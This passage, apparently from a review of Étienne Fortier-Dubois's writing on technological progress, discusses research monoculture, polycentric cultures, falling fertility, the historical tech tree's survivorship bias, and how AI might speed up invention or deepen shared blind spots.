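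Monoculture makes the first threat worse. Scientists and inventors rarely work in isolation now, so they learn quickly from one another's successes and failures. But if a bad idea becomes fashionable, or a good one unpopular, progress can stall everywhere at once. He thinks hostility to technology can spread between countries in the same way.

Suppose five research centres each have a 20% chance of adopting a bad idea that stalls their work. If they all follow the same fashion, there is a 20% chance that all five stall. If they decide independently, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. On average one centre in five stalls in either case, but independence makes it very likely that at least one keeps making progress, and the others can then see its results and change course.

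Fortier-Dubois published an essay called "We Need Polycentric Cultures of Progress" a couple of months earlier, around March 2026, according to the dates on Reletter. "Polycentric" means having several centres, and the title suggests he would address this problem by having several cultures pursue progress in their own ways, instead of one movement with one set of ideas.

The centres can't be too separate, though, and the Jacobs review gives one of the best examples of why. Higgins, a hamlet in the Appalachian mountains, had no road fit for a wagon until the 1920s. Its people, descended from British settlers, gradually forgot how to make candles and weave on a loom. When Jacobs's aunt, a missionary, proposed a stone church in 1922, they told her that mortar wasn't strong enough to hold one up. So the centres need enough contact to learn from one another, but not so much that they all follow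 the same fashion, and the right amount is hard to determine in practice.

His third worry is falling fertility, which he expects to do most of its damage after the coming decade. Fewer people will have fewer new ideas and less reason to want growth. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, so at 1.4 each generation is two-thirds the size of the last, and after three generations the population is down to 30% of its original size. The number of researchers could still grow for a long time if more people had the education and money to do research. Fortier-Dubois hopes that the shortage of people will encourage enough automation to delay the effects.

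### Does past invention make future solutions likely?

Fortier-Dubois argues that no invention was ever a miracle, because each came from specific people working on specific problems, and that humanity has "a pretty good track record at finding solutions". He is responding to a claim he says he often hears, that nobody should expect a technological solution to climate change because that would be like hoping for a miracle.

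But a track record should include failures as well as successes, and the historical tech tree contains only things that worked. To calculate a success rate, we would also need to know how many problems people tried to solve. Suppose that each of the tree's 2,250 technologies solved one problem. The tree would look the same whether people had worked on 2,500 problems and solved 90% of them or worked on 225,000 and solved 1%.

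Fortier-Dubois borrows a term from Nadia Asparouhova's book *Antimemetics* and says that a technological solution might stay "antimemetic" for years or decades before it suddenly becomes viable and spreads everywhere. The hourglass, which arrived late, fits this pattern. The idea is less comforting for climate change, where a solution that arrived a century late would come too late to prevent much of the damage.

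He answers both points by saying that he isn't forecasting anything. He says nobody can predict which solutions people will find to unsolved problems, and in the Asterisk essay he says the tree can't be used to work out the next big technology. He objects only to the idea that invention is a kind of magic. He is right about that, and examples of people solving hard problems through ordinary work are enough to show it, without a success rate. They show that a technical solution to climate change is possible. Judging how likely it is, or how soon it might come, requires looking at the particular technologies and how quickly they are improving.

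GLP-1 drugs are a good example of a solution that most people didn't expect. He mentions geoengineering alongside them, but millions of people have taken the drugs, while nobody has yet tried to cool the whole planet on purpose.

He also says progress only happens when people believe they can control it. Belief surely helps, since few people will fund or attempt something they think impossible. But growers in the Azores discovered by accident how to make pineapples flower, and the Geissler tube was a toy before it led to electronics.

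### AI, research and the next tree

Fortier-Dubois expects AI to speed up many parts of research and invention. He told the New Books Network that research assistants and general-purpose language models will make it easier to start doing research and raise the standard for truly novel work. If anyone can write custom software or analyse a dataset in an afternoon, more people can do research, but a paper no longer stands out mainly for its competent analysis. He quotes his friend Alexander Kustov, a political scientist who was a fellow in the same year, as saying that AI can already do social science research better than most professors.

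He works for a company that makes one of these assistants, so he has an interest in the answer, but he doesn't say that AI will speed up everything. He says other bottlenecks will remain "for the foreseeable future", and he expects more opportunity for fast progress as people remove them. A hypothetical example supports this. Suppose software and data analysis take up 40% of a project's time and AI makes them ten times faster. The project now takes 64% of the original time. Halving the time spent on everything else, by recruiting patients faster for example, reduces the total to 34%. That makes the AI-assisted project almost 1.9 times faster, whereas the same improvement without AI would have made the original project only about 1.4 times faster.

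Mathematics has few of the other bottlenecks, since a proof needs no patients, laboratory or factory. Medicine and engineering have plenty.

AI could also strengthen the monoculture he worries about. If researchers everywhere ask the same few models, they may all get the same suggestions and have the same blind spots.

In the Asterisk essay, he says that people may be close to automating technological development itself. If so, he writes, the historical tech tree would be a record of everything that came before a new tree branched off, perhaps one whose connections are "more opaque to us". His definition of technology covers only what humans create, although he notes that future technologies may come from AI.

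His way of drawing connections would also be harder to apply, because it relies on inventors and historians writing down where ideas came from. A design produced by an AI system that has learned from millions of documents may have no particular ancestor. The system could also leave a complete record of its search that is far too long for anyone to read.

If people distrust technology partly because they don't understand where it comes from, inventions that even experts can't trace will give them more reason to distrust it. AI could then speed up invention and also increase the cultural hostility to technology that he considers the main threat to progress.

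In the interview and the Asterisk essay, Fortier-Dubois discusses AI as a means of research and invention. He doesn't discuss alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) or the risk of an AI catastrophe. The newsletter posts listed by Reletter and on his Roots of Progress Institute profile have titles about other subjects, so his views on these two topics are unknown.
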